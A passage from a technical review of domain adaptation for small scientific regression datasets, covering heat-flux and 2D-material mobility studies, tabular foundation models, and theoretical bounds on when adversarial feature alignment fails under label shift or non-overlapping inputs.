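The formula prevents a collapse in accuracy when only nine labels are available, but it makes almost no difference when there are thousands. The nine labels contribute little, since the hybrid ensemble improved on the formula by less than one percentage point. The Bayesian correction made the formula's predictions worse, yet its estimated uncertainty was the smallest of the three Bayesian networks, so a correction learned from very few labels can do harm even when the model's estimated uncertainty is low.

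In the channel study, Furlong and colleagues combined each training method with three formulas: the tube formulas Biasi and Bowring, and Sudo-Kaminaga, which was derived from rectangular channels. The table gives the mean relative error in per cent on the 60 test runs, averaged over 100 seeds.

| Formula | Formula alone | From scratch | Direct transfer | Staged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 11.45 | 9.27 | 7.43 |
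| Biasi | 15.59 | 7.45 | 6.87 | 5.03 |
| Bowring | 19.97 | 8.14 | 7.80 | 5.64 |
| Sudo-Kaminaga | 47.76 | 11.09 | 8.96 | 6.28 |

A network trained from scratch to correct the Biasi formula reached 7.45%, practically the same as the staged network without a formula. It used no tube measurements directly and needed neither an adversary nor a Bayesian stage. But the Biasi formula contains knowledge from tube experiments, so this is also transfer from source to target, with the source data condensed into an equation. This method is worth trying first when such a formula is available.

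Adding the staged method to the Biasi formula reduced the error by another third, to 5.03%. The reduction was about the same proportion without a formula, so the two approaches seem to contribute different things. The quality of the formula also matters, since correcting the Sudo-Kaminaga formula from scratch was hardly better than using no formula.

### Carrier mobility in two-dimensional materials

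A materials science study gives a clearer comparison of training with and without alignment. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *From bulk effective mass to 2D carrier mobility accurate prediction*, predicted carrier mobility, which describes how easily electrons move through a material in an electric field. The target materials were two-dimensional semiconductors, which are sheets one or a few atoms thick, and the researchers had mobility values for 178 of them. The source was a large database of effective masses in bulk crystals. An electron's effective mass describes how strongly it responds to a force inside a crystal, and materials with a low effective mass tend to have high mobility.

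Source and target therefore differ in both the materials and the quantity to predict. Adversarial training used the bulk effective masses for the regression loss and inputs from both groups of materials for the domain loss. Chen and colleagues then discarded the regressor, combined the encoder's features with expert features such as crystal symmetry and layer thickness, and trained boosted trees on the mobility values. This step avoids the scale problem that affects alignment in regression, because the trees learn to map features to output directly from target labels.

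They kept this design fixed and varied the features. Without adversarial training, the transferred features gave worse predictions than the original material descriptors, a case of negative transfer. Adversarial training reduced the negative transfer, and adding the expert features gave the best results. Since the target labels and final model were the same, this is good evidence that alignment made the transferred features more useful. The heat-flux study is weaker evidence on this point because it introduced alignment and Bayesian training together.

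The final models explained 88% of the variation in electron mobility and 90% in hole mobility (a hole is a missing electron that behaves like a positive charge). The mean error was 0.19 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. These figures come from 20-fold cross-validation with randomly chosen materials, so they estimate accuracy on new materials from the same population.

In a test that went somewhat further, Chen and colleagues applied the mobility model to databases of two-dimensional materials and selected 21 semiconductors with predicted mobilities far above that of silicon. They then calculated the mobilities with the standard physical approximation. Predictions and calculations agreed about as well as in cross-validation, with an R² above 0.82. This is encouraging because selecting extreme predictions usually also selects large errors. They caution that the method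 has not been tested for transfer between more dissimilar materials, such as from ordered crystals to disordered alloys.

For the transition metal dichalcogenides, Chen and colleagues used mobilities from a more accurate calculation. Here the model relied more on electronic and symmetry features than on the aligned ones. Effective mass has no obvious correlation with mobility in this family of materials, so even well-aligned features were less useful for predicting it.

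### Several sources

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Domain Transfer Learning for Accurate Property Prediction in Two-Dimensional Materials*, extended this work to five sources with between 3,846 and 16,569 materials each. Two sources contain properties of two-dimensional materials and the other three, properties of bulk crystals. The target dataset has 230 mobility values from the more accurate calculation. The encoder trains with a regression loss, an adversarial loss and an MMD loss together.

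With so few target labels, combining the sources is a problem in itself. Joining the features from all five into one long vector led to overfitting. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a separate model $f_s$ for each source and averaged the predictions:

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_s\omega_s(x)f_s(x)$$

The weights $\omega_s$ vary with the material and are larger for models with smaller prediction errors. If they are inversely proportional to the errors, two models with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 receive weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The combined model did better than every single-source model for all target samples of 90 to 180 materials. Removing the effective masses or the formation energies reduced accuracy the most.

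The study compares simple pooling and the weighted ensemble, each with and without alignment. The weighted ensemble beat pooling in both cases, and the ensemble with alignment was best overall. This supports the 2024 finding that alignment helps, but it is hard to tell how much because the results appear in a chart and the discussion gives no numbers. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the domain classifier from that of MMD, so a simpler method with MMD alone might have done just as well.

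Zhang and colleagues emphasised extrapolation more. For materials with mobilities beyond the main range of the training data, the error was 0.98 with one source and 0.23 with several. For materials within that range, it was 0.09. If these errors are on the logarithmic scale of the 2024 study, 0.98 means being wrong by a factor of nearly 10, and 0.23 by a factor of 1.7.

This is a large improvement, but the comparison is between one source and several, not between training with and without alignment. The additional sources bring tens of thousands of labelled materials and four more properties, which alone could explain the improvement. Testing extrapolation in the four-way comparison would have been more informative.

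It is also uncertain how far the test extrapolates. The region is defined by mobility, which is the output, so its materials need not have unusual structures. The final models are boosted trees, which rarely predict far beyond the range of their training outputs, so an error as low as 0.23 suggests that many of the test materials were near the edge of that range. Zhang and colleagues describe the region as one where target data are extremely scarce, which is less demanding than a region with no target data.

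### In-context tabular models

The comparisons so far used ordinary neural networks or boosted trees as the alternative to adaptation. TabPFN is a newer, stronger alternative for small tables of data. It is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, pretrained on millions of synthetic datasets. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) explains that the user supplies the labelled inputs, their outputs and the new inputs together, and the network returns all predictions in a single pass without changing its weights. The labelled data serve as context, much like examples in a prompt to a language model.

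TabPFN suits problems with a few hundred labels and has no training run to stabilise or adaptation strength to choose. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) explains that, for regression, TabPFN divides the output range into intervals and assigns a probability to each. The mean of this distribution is the prediction, and its variance measures the uncertainty. This uncertainty estimate doesn't require a separate Bayesian stage, but it must still be checked against actual errors.

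Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *In Context Learning Foundation Models for Materials Property Prediction with Small Datasets*, tested TabPFN on six materials datasets with 636 to 18,928 samples. Using only chemical composition, it beat the best published composition-based models on five of the six by 2% to 10%, with the largest gain on a dataset of 1,265 materials. It did not beat the best models that use crystal structure, which have information that composition alone does not provide. On the smallest dataset, its error was 44.7 millielectronvolts per atom, compared with 45.6 for the best composition-based model and 33.2 for the best structure-based one.

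Li and colleagues also gave TabPFN features from trained graph neural networks, which improved results slightly on some datasets and worsened them on others. Aligned features could be used in the same way. In the mobility studies, for instance, TabPFN could replace the boosted trees.

All of these tests used random splits. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out that TabPFN and similar models rest on the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Nothing in the procedure aligns the two. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested recent versions of two such models on 14 classification datasets and found that the accuracy lost under a shift ranged from negligible to catastrophic.

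*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests a mild shift, between US states. TabPFN-3.5 classified 83.2% of Massachusetts cases correctly with labelled data from that state, and 78.0% with labelled data from Arizona. In Michigan, however, it did slightly better with data from Massachusetts than with Michigan's own data. Its accuracy averaged 78.3% over three transfers, compared with 78.2% for an older version, so the newer model was hardly more robust. These results are for classification and do not show how large the errors would be in regression.

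TabPFN would be an easy baseline to add for the heat-flux problem. It could learn from the 320 channel runs alone, either by predicting heat flux directly or by correcting the Biasi formula. It could also be given a sample of the tube data, with an extra column to distinguish tubes from channels. Furlong and colleagues compared only their own networks and the three formulas, so we don't know whether the staged method would beat this much simpler approach.

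## When the outputs are distributed differently in source and target

The highest heat flux in the channel data is less than half the highest in the tube data, which is a problem for every alignment method. If the encoder gave channels and tubes exactly the same distribution of features, the regressor would predict the same range of heat fluxes for both, and many predictions would be wrong. Furlong and colleagues could correct such errors afterwards with target labels, but unsupervised adaptation has no target labels to use.

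The problem also arises without label shift in the strict sense, because a new range of a design parameter usually produces a new range of outputs, even when the relation between input and output stays the same.

### The least error that exact alignment allows

The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$ measures how far apart two output distributions are, in the units of the output. For two samples of equal size, sort both and average the absolute differences between values of the same rank. In general,

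$$W_1(P,Q)=\int_0^1\left|F_P^{-1}(t)-F_Q^{-1}(t)\right|dt$$

where $F_P^{-1}(t)$ is the value below which a share $t$ of the distribution $P$ lies. Source outputs of 2, 4 and 6 and target outputs of 3, 6 and 9 are 2 apart on average, so $W_1=2$. Two distributions with the same average can also be far apart: between 2, 4, 6 and 0, 4, 8 the distance is 1.33.

Let $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ be the distributions of the true outputs in the source and target, and let $\hat Y_S$ and $\hat Y_T$ be the distributions of the predictions. The argument has three steps.

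1. Matching each prediction with its own true output is one way to turn $\hat Y_S$ into $Y_S$, and its average cost is the mean absolute error. $W_1$ is the cost of the cheapest way, so $W_1(\hat Y_S,Y_S)\le\mathrm{MAE}_S$. The same holds in the target.
2. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions, because one regressor computes them all. Then $W_1(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)=0$.
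3. $W_1$ obeys the triangle inequality, so $W_1(Y_S,Y_T)$ is at most $W_1(Y_S,\hat Y_S)+W_1(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)+W_1(\hat Y_T,Y_T)$.

Together these give

$$\mathrm{MAE}_S+\mathrm{MAE}_T\ge W_1(Y_S,Y_T)$$

Zhao (2021) proved this inequality in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* for a different problem, in which a model's predictions must have the same distribution in two demographic groups. Here the two groups are the source and target. A corollary for squared error is that the mean squared errors on source and target add up to at least half the squared difference between their average outputs.

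The two sides of the inequality can be equal, as in the earlier example where alignment made every target prediction 1 too low. There, $W_1$ is 1 and the source error is zero.

The inequality sets a lower bound only on the sum of the two errors, so a model with labels from both domains could divide the error between them. In unsupervised adaptation, the regression loss keeps the source error low, which leaves nearly all of the error in the target. With a $W_1$ of 2 and a source error of 0.2, the target error is at least 1.8.

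The added error is negligible if $W_1$ is small compared with the errors the model makes anyway. Zhao trained networks on law school records and penalised differences between two groups' features. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two groups' predictions fell from 0.296 to 0.048, while the sum of their errors stayed at 0.069. On dSprites $W_1$ is zero, so DANN's good results there are not evidence about this conflict.

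When alignment is incomplete, the middle term in step 3 remains:

$$\mathrm{MAE}_S+\mathrm{MAE}_T\ge W_1(Y_S,Y_T)-W_1(\hat Y_S,\hat Y_T)$$

If the predictions are accurate in both domains, their distributions must therefore differ about as much as those of the true outputs. As with the discrepancy, a domain loss close to chance does not guarantee that the remaining difference is small.

### The corresponding bound for classification

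Zhao and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for binary classification. Let $d_{JS}$ be the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measured in bits so that it runs from 0 to 1. If the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions, the error rates satisfy

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ge\frac12\left[d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right]^2$$

The proof uses the same chain of distances, with $d_{JS}$ in place of $W_1$. But a classifier with error rate $\varepsilon$ can change the label distribution by up to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in this distance, and the square root weakens the result.

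Li, Murias and colleagues (2019), in *On Target Shift in Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, illustrate the conflict with a source that contains 90% zeros and 10% ones and a target with the opposite proportions. Knowing the digit is enough to guess the domain correctly 90% of the time. A perfect digit classifier therefore needs features that reveal the domain, while domain-adversarial training pushes the domain classifier's accuracy down towards 50%.

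For these proportions and exactly matched features, the bound of Zhao and colleagues is 0.27. The Wasserstein inequality gives 0.8, and it applies here because the mean absolute error of predictions that are 0 or 1 is the error rate. The Wasserstein bound is also more useful for regression, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence in the first bound does not depend on the size of the outputs. Two ranges of heat flux that do not overlap have the same divergence whether the gap between them is small or large.

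Alignment can still fail even when the output distributions agree, which makes both bounds zero. In Zhao and colleagues' own counterexample, the label distributions are equal and the joint error is 1.

### An experiment with three kinds of shift

Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, tested what happens in regression when different shifts occur separately and together. The test case is a simulated detector for air showers, the cascades of particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere. Nine ground stations, 1,500 metres apart in a square grid, each record a pulse. From these pulses and the station positions, a small network predicts the energy $E$ of the shower on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, where 1 unit is a factor of ten. The area under a pulse depends on the station's distance $r$ from the axis of the shower:

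$$S(r,E)=100\cdot10^E\left(\frac{r}{800\text{ m}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

The regressor learns from 40,000 labelled simulated events, with energies spread evenly over the whole range. The domain classifier compares 30,000 unlabelled target events with a separate adaptation sample of 30,000 simulated events, whose energies follow the physicist's best guess at the target distribution. Standard DANN uses a single source sample for both purposes, so it doesn't need this guess.

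Kharuk could switch on three differences between the simulation and the target:

- A nuisance shift: target pulses have a sharper shape but the same area.
- A physics shift: the exponent $\beta$ is 3 in the simulation, but in the target it rises with energy from 3 to 3.5.
- A label shift: energies in the adaptation sample average 0.4, while those in the target average 0.286.

The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance between the predicted and true energy distributions of the target, averaged over five random seeds. Without any shift, the distance is 0.003, the lowest value the detector noise allows.

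| Shift | Without adaptation | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Physics | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Label | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Physics and label | 0.143 | 0.14 |

The nuisance shift is the ideal case for DANN. The network can infer the energy from the height, width or area of a pulse, but only the area has the same relationship to energy in both domains. The mean absolute error of individual predictions fell from 0.054 to 0.008, or from about 13% to 2% in energy.

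DANN's success with the physics shift is more surprising, because a pulse of a given size now corresponds to different energies in the two domains. For example, a target shower with $E=0.5$ and $\beta=3.25$ produces a signal of 33 at a station 1,600 metres from its axis. If $\beta$ were 3, that signal would imply $E=0.42$. But a second station at another distance shows how fast the signal falls off, and the network can recover 0.5 from the two signals together. One rule that the network could learn therefore fits both domains, so the joint error on the full set of inputs is small.

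The distance to the true distribution overstates DANN's performance in this test, because the adaptation sample had exactly the right energy distribution. Matching the target predictions to that distribution would lower the distance even if individual predictions were poor. The slope of the predictions against the true energies is better evidence, and it rose from 0.49 to 0.97, where 1 is ideal.

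The domains remained distinguishable from the features after adaptation. The domain loss ended at $\ln 2$, but a new linear classifier could identify the domain of 94% of events, compared with 83% before adaptation. Kharuk attributes this to the network having to measure $\beta$ to correct for it, since the domain can be inferred from $\beta$. DANN therefore worked here without the feature alignment that its theoretical justification depends on.

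With label shift alone, the network had already reached the noise limit without adaptation, so adaptation could only make it worse. DANN with $\lambda=0.05$ tripled the distance. At $\lambda=0.15$ and above, training collapsed, the source error grew tenfold, and the predictions no longer bore any relation to the true energies.

The harm at $\lambda=0.05$ was much smaller than exact alignment would have caused. The energy distributions of the adaptation sample and the target are 0.114 apart, so under exact alignment the two mean absolute errors would have added up to at least 0.114. A classifier given only the true energies can identify the domain of about 66% of events, which corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 0.62, so in this problem a distance close to zero would be a sign that the predictions are wrong.

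When physics shift and label shift occurred together, no DANN setting was useful. The best distance was 0.14, about the same as without adaptation. The slope went from 0.49 to 1.22, so predictions that had been too close together were now too spread out.

### Why labelled data keep the predictions in place in one case only

Under label shift alone, a target shower looks exactly like a simulated shower of the same energy. The network cannot change its prediction for one without changing it for the other, and the regression loss penalises any change that makes predictions for the labelled events less accurate. Under a physics shift, target showers look different from simulated ones, so the network can change its predictions for them without changing those for the simulated showers.

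Suppose the inputs are 1, 2 and 3, the output equals the input, and the three values are equally common in the source. In the target, 60% of the inputs are 1, 30% are 2 and 10% are 3. The outputs average 2 in the source and 1.5 in the target. The network can make its average predictions match in the two domains only by changing its predictions for 1, 2 or 3, which all have source labels.

If the network also receives a second input that is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point, like the geometry code in the earlier example, it can add 0.5 to its prediction whenever this input is 1. The average source and target predictions then agree and the regression loss is unchanged, but every target prediction is 0.5 too high.

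The network has the same freedom under a physics shift alone, but that freedom does less damage because the adaptation sample has the right energy distribution, so alignment moves the target predictions towards correct values. When the guessed energy distribution is wrong, alignment moves the predictions towards wrong values, and no labelled event limits how far they move.

By this reasoning, label shift alone should do more damage if the labelled data do not cover the target. An independent experiment by Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), reported in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, fits that expectation. They trained networks to recover 256-pixel images of digits from blurred versions, so each output is a list of 256 numbers. They used 50,000 labelled source images and 1,000 unlabelled target images. The table gives the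 normalised root mean squared error on the target, with the range over three adaptation strengths.

| What differs in the target | Without adaptation | DANN | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another collection | 0.252 | 0.342–0.373 | 0.312–0.393 |
| More blur | 0.169 | 0.109–0.135 | 0.134–0.325 |
| Random black and white pixels | 0.326 | 0.207–0.252 | 0.253–0.324 |
| Blacked-out rows | 0.326 | 0.173–0.223 | 0.175–0.324 |

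DANN helped whenever the camera or its images had a defect that was absent from the source. When only the digits changed, which is label shift in the strict sense, it raised the error by at least 36%, although the features matched much better. The digits in the second collection have narrower margins, so they use parts of the image that are nearly always empty in the source, and the labelled images provide little information about those parts. Kharuk's labelled events, however, covered the entire range of energies. A new input region is more like the digit example, because its outputs often lie partly outside the range of the source labels.

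### Reweighting the source by predicted output

If the adaptation sample had the same output distribution as the target, $W_1(Y_S,Y_T)$ would be zero and alignment would no longer conflict with accuracy. Giving each source event a weight can achieve this without new data. The correct weight for an event with output $y$ is $p_T(y)/p_S(y)$, but $p_T(y)$ is unknown. Kharuk's adaptive domain adaptation estimates the weights from the network's own predictions:

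1. Set all weights to 1.
2. Train for one pass through the data. The regression loss uses the labelled events without weights. In the domain loss, each event of the adaptation sample counts according to its weight.
3. Predict the energy of every event in the adaptation sample and the target, and sort the predictions into ten equal bins.
4. For each bin $b$, divide the share of target predictions by the share of predictions for the adaptation sample, and limit the result to between 0.01 and 30:

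$$\tilde w_b=\frac{\hat p_T(b)}{\hat p_A(b)}$$

5. Move the weights part of the way, $w_b\leftarrow0.3\,\tilde w_b+0.7\,w_b$, and return to step 2.

If a bin holds 10% of the predictions for the adaptation sample and 20% of those for the target, $\tilde w_b$ is 2 and the first update raises the weight from 1 to 1.3. Changing the weight gradually prevents oscillations.

Kharuk compared this method with DANN for three versions of the physics shift and a range of guesses at the target distribution. The table gives the distance between the predicted and true energy distributions.

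| Method | Correct guess | Average energy 0.3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 0.008–0.030 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Adaptive reweighting | about 0.05 | 0.03–0.09 |

Reweighting limits the damage from wrongly assuming that the outputs have the same distribution in source and target. When the distributions do match, reweighting does worse than DANN, because the true weights are all 1 and the estimated weights fluctuate around 1, which adds noise to the domain loss.

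The estimated weights can also reinforce the network's errors. If the physics shift makes the network overestimate target energies, too many target predictions fall into the high bins. High-energy events in the adaptation sample then receive larger weights, and alignment pushes the target predictions even higher. When the shift caused overestimates ($\beta$ falling from 3 to 2.8), the error grew from 0.05 to 0.09 as the guess got worse. With the strongest shift in the other direction, a guess that was too high partly cancelled the network's underestimates, and the error fell from 0.078 to 0.046. Neither error grew without limit.

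Kharuk also used MMD to align the features separately within each bin of predicted energy. This had the same weakness, since a wrong prediction puts an event into the wrong bin, and it never improved on reweighting alone.

Reweighting is safer than DANN under label shift, but a bad enough guess can make it worse than no adaptation. With nuisance and label shift together, the unadapted network had a distance of 0.057. Reweighting lowered this to about 0.01 when the guess was nearly right, but raised it to at least 0.10 when the guess was 0.3 too high. With all three shifts and a falling $\beta$, the distance with reweighting rose to 0.12, compared with 0.07 for the unadapted network.

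Attaching the domain classifier to the part of the network that processes single pulses helped in the nuisance case. With reweighting, the distance then stayed near 0.035 for every guess. But this requires knowing that the shift affects only the pulse shape. With nuisance and physics shift together, the result was three times worse when a pulse-level classifier was the only domain classifier influencing that part of the network, because a classifier that receives one pulse at a time has no information about the distance to the shower.

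### Improving the guess

A trained network often estimates the target distribution more accurately than the original guess. Kharuk therefore simulated a new adaptation sample with the predicted distribution, trained again, and repeated this until the prediction stopped changing.

When all three shifts were present, $\beta$ was falling and the guess was 0.31 too high, a few rounds reduced the distance from 0.113 to 0.045, which is better than no adaptation. When $\beta$ was rising and the guess was less wrong, the distance rose slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062. A prediction that has stopped changing may therefore still be biased.

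For nuisance and label shift, iteration worked best when combined with staged training, in which the pulse encoder is first trained by adaptation alone, without energy labels, and then frozen. For guesses that were 0.11 to 0.31 too high, one or two rounds reduced the distance to about 0.01. All of this requires a simulator that can produce new events with any chosen distribution of outputs, so it is not possible with experimental source data such as the tube measurements.

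Sometimes there is a physical reason to expect equal output distributions. *The Domain Adaptation Problem in photometric redshift estimation* (Treyer, Ait-Ouahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial adaptation to estimate galaxies' redshifts, a measure of their distance. Nearly all the labels came from one small field of the sky, and the network was applied to several others. Large fields should contain similar mixtures of galaxies, but a small one can contain unusually dense clusters at particular distances. The researchers removed about 14% of the labelled galaxies to smooth out the resulting peaks in the redshift distribution, leaving about 155,000.

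One of their three checks tested whether predicted redshifts had the same distribution in the other fields as in the labelled field. Predictions that the adversary had wrongly pulled towards the source distribution would also pass this check. The other two are more informative because they compare predictions with the measured redshifts of individual galaxies and with a group of galaxies known to lie at one redshift.

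### Earlier work on classification

Reweighting the domain loss was first used in classification, where each class needs only one weight. Li, Murias and colleagues estimated the target class proportions by averaging the source features within each class and finding the mixture of those averages that best matched the average target features.

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, used the classifier's known errors instead. Let $C$ be the matrix of how often each predicted class occurs together with each true class in the source, and $\mu$ the shares of predicted classes in the target. If the features of each class have the same distribution in both domains, the weights are

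$$w=C^{-1}\mu$$

Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and a classifier labels 80% of each correctly. If 90% of target points belong to the first class, the classifier assigns 74% of them to it. Kharuk's method divides the predicted target share by the predicted source share, which would give the first class a weight of $0.74/0.5=1.48$. The matrix formula gives the correct value, 1.8. Correcting for prediction errors would hardly have mattered in the air-shower test, because source predictions were off by only about 0.005 and the bins were 0.1 wide. With a less accurate regressor, simple division would underestimate the shift.

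Across 100 artificial digit tasks in which source and target had different class proportions, reweighting with estimated weights always improved on DANN, by 6.55 percentage points on average. With the true weights, the gain was 8.14 points. Weighting only the domain loss produced nearly all of the improvement, so most of the harm comes from having the domain classifier compare source and target data with different class proportions.

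In a larger benchmark, *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested 13 adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of distributions, including tabular data, and also found widespread failures when class proportions changed. Correcting for the proportions often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy, but changed it by less than 0.5 points when the proportions were equal. Unnecessary reweighting did considerably more harm in Kharuk's regression test.

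Regression is harder because the weight is an unknown function of a continuous output. Under strict label shift, this function $w(y)$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}=\int w(y)\,p_S(y\mid x)\,dy$$

The left side can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. But the integral averages $w$ over all outputs that are plausible for a given input, and undoing this averaging magnifies any noise in the estimate. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, derived the best possible rate at which the error in $w$ can shrink. For a moderately smooth $w$ (a smoothness parameter of 1 in their theory), this rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. They also showed that with too few samples the error in the weights dominates the error of the final regression.

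### What carries over when labels are few

Kharuk's benchmark has plenty of data of every kind, so its results do not transfer directly to small datasets. The Wasserstein inequality still applies to them, because it concerns the distributions themselves and holds for any number of labels.

The protection that labelled data offered under label shift alone is likely to be weaker with only a few hundred labels. Forty thousand labelled events, spread evenly over all energies, determine the prediction for almost every kind of shower. A few hundred leave the network more freedom between the labelled points, and adaptation could distort its predictions there while barely increasing the regression loss. The tripled distance in Kharuk's test may therefore be close to the best case.

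Reweighting also becomes unreliable when there are few target inputs. With 75 inputs, a bin that should contain 10% of them holds 7.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6, so its weight is uncertain by about 35% even if every prediction is correct. With 30,000 inputs, the uncertainty is 2%. Using fewer bins reduces the noise but corrects the distribution less precisely.

A few target labels help more directly. If 75 labelled points are a random sample of the target, they estimate its average output to within about 12% of the outputs' standard deviation. Experimenters often choose their test points deliberately, however, and such points may not represent the target. Comparing the target and source averages before training can show that exact alignment would cause large errors, since $W_1$ is at least as large as the difference between them. Including the target labels in the regression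 loss also limits how far alignment can move the target predictions. In the example with the domain code, one labelled target point would be enough to reveal the false offset of 0.5.

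## When source and target inputs barely overlap

Label shift makes exact alignment harmful even when source and target cover the same inputs. Alignment can also fail when the target inputs lie where the source has few or no points, because many encoders can then match the two feature distributions equally well, each pairing the target points with different source points. These encoders can all reach the same domain loss and the same regression loss, so minimising the objective need not select the correct one.

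### Many perfect alignments

Suppose that $y=x^2$, with source inputs spread evenly over 0 to 1 and target inputs over 1 to 2. One possible encoder keeps the source inputs as they are and subtracts 1 from every target input. The features then have the same distribution in both domains, and a regressor can fit the source labels exactly. But it predicts $(x-1)^2$ for a target input $x$, so the mean squared error on the target is

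$$\int_1^2\left[x^2-(x-1)^2\right]^2dx=\int_1^2(2x-1)^2dx=\frac{13}{3}\approx4.33$$

Another encoder reflects the target inputs, giving $x$ the feature $2-x$. The alignment and the source fit are again perfect, but the target error is 5.33. Predicting the source average for every target input would give an error of 4.76. Without adaptation, a straight line fitted to the source, $x-\frac16$, has a target error of only 1.34, and a quadratic fitted to the source has zero target error.

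No exact alignment with zero source error can do better than 4.33 here. The target predictions must have the same distribution as the source outputs, so only their order can vary. The shift gives the lowest prediction to the lowest true output and so on upwards, which minimises the squared error, and the reflection reverses this order, which maximises it. (The minimum is so high because of label shift: target outputs run from 1 to 4 and source outputs from 0 to 1.)

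Without label shift, some alignments are correct, but the data still do not show which. The true relation in the target could be $(x-1)^2$, if the quantity repeats with a period of 1, or $(2-x)^2$, if it is symmetric about $x=1$. Both relations are consistent with the same source data and target inputs. The table gives the target error in each case.

| True relation in the target | Shift | Reflection | Straight line |
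|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ | 4.33 | 5.33 | 1.34 |
| $(x-1)^2$ | 0 | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| $(2-x)^2$ | 0.33 | 0 | 1.34 |

In the last two rows, the target outputs have a variance of 0.089, so the wrong alignment has almost four times the mean squared error of always predicting their average. One target label at $x=2$ would distinguish these three relations, because the outputs there are 4, 1 and 0.

A neural network may find some alignments more easily than others. The continuous encoder $z=1-|x-1|$ produces the reflection and needs only two standard hidden units, while the shift needs an encoder that jumps at $x=1$. A tendency towards smooth encoders therefore favours the reflection, which has the largest error of all the alignments if $y=x^2$.

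The classification counterexample of Zhao and colleagues has the same structure. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The label is 1 for source inputs above −0.5 and target inputs below 1.5, and 0 otherwise, so a classifier that outputs 1 only between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in both domains. The encoder adds 1 to source inputs and subtracts 1 from target inputs, which makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1. Features above 0.5 now have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target, and features below 0.5 have the opposite labels. Any output for a given feature is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so a classifier's source and target error rates always add up to 1. If the encoder had also reflected the target inputs, the domains would have aligned just as well, and a classifier with no source error would have had no target error.

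A less flexible encoder may be unable to align the source and target features incorrectly. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a two-dimensional example in which the source and target have separate supports and slightly different class proportions. The best linear encoder minimises the target error but cannot match the features exactly because the proportions differ. A flexible encoder can match them exactly and bring the training objective to zero while misclassifying every target point, so minimising the objective selects the worse model.

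Chuang and colleagues also trained DANN with encoders of different depths. As they added layers, the target error fell and then rose. With the deepest encoders, it was 19.8% above its minimum for transfer from plain digits to digits on coloured backgrounds, and 8.8% above it for transfer from street digits to handwritten ones. Depth had much less effect on accuracy for new source images, so a source validation set would be a poor guide for choosing the depth.

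Simple encoders can also fail. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from Johansson and colleagues in which the inputs $(x_1,x_2)$ lie in a square centred on zero. The source fills the upper left quarter, with label 1, and the lower right quarter, with label 0. The target fills the upper right quarter, with label 1, and the lower left quarter, with label 0. Keeping only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ allows perfect source predictions and perfect alignment, but the encoder that keeps $x_1$ leads to a wrong prediction for every target input, while the one that keeps $x_2$ gets them all right.

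DANN can succeed without overlap if we change this example slightly, so that all target points lie on the vertical line $x_1=0$. Only $x_2$ can then match the source distribution, so alignment selects the right feature. Wu, Guo and colleagues give the same explanation for DANN's success on digits with coloured backgrounds, where the digit's shape is the only predictive signal that both domains share. DANN is less likely to succeed on a new range of a design parameter, because the parameter that separates the domains usually affects the output too.

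### What the encoder has to lose

Under covariate shift, an invertible encoder preserves the relation from input to output because it gives different inputs different features. But if the source and target inputs do not overlap, their features will not overlap either. Aligning the features requires an encoder that maps source and target inputs to the same features, which is harmless only if the inputs it merges have the same expected output.

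Johansson and colleagues analysed this loss of information at about the same time as Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues describe Johansson's result as an upper bound on target error that includes the error due to non-invertible encoders. The bound depends on how much of the target support the source support covers, not on whether the two densities match. Matching densities is often unnecessary, because a model that is accurate throughout the source support remains accurate when target inputs fall in some parts of it more often than source inputs do.

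Wu, Guo and colleagues replaced the upper bound with an exact equation. They derived it for cross-entropy, but the same steps work for squared error. Let $m_S(z)$ and $v_S(z)$ be the mean and variance of the output for source points with feature $z$, and $m_T(z)$ and $v_T(z)$ the same for the target. If the regressor is the best possible one for the source, $r=m_S$, then

$$R_T=R_S+\mathbb{E}_T\left[(m_T-m_S)^2+v_T-v_S\right]+\left(\mathbb{E}_T[v_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[v_S]\right)$$

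The middle term measures how much the relation between features and output differs between the domains. The last term measures whether target features fall where source outputs are harder to predict. Matching the feature distributions makes the last term zero but does not control the middle term. In the $x^2$ example with the shift, $(m_T-m_S)^2$ accounts for the entire error of 4.33.

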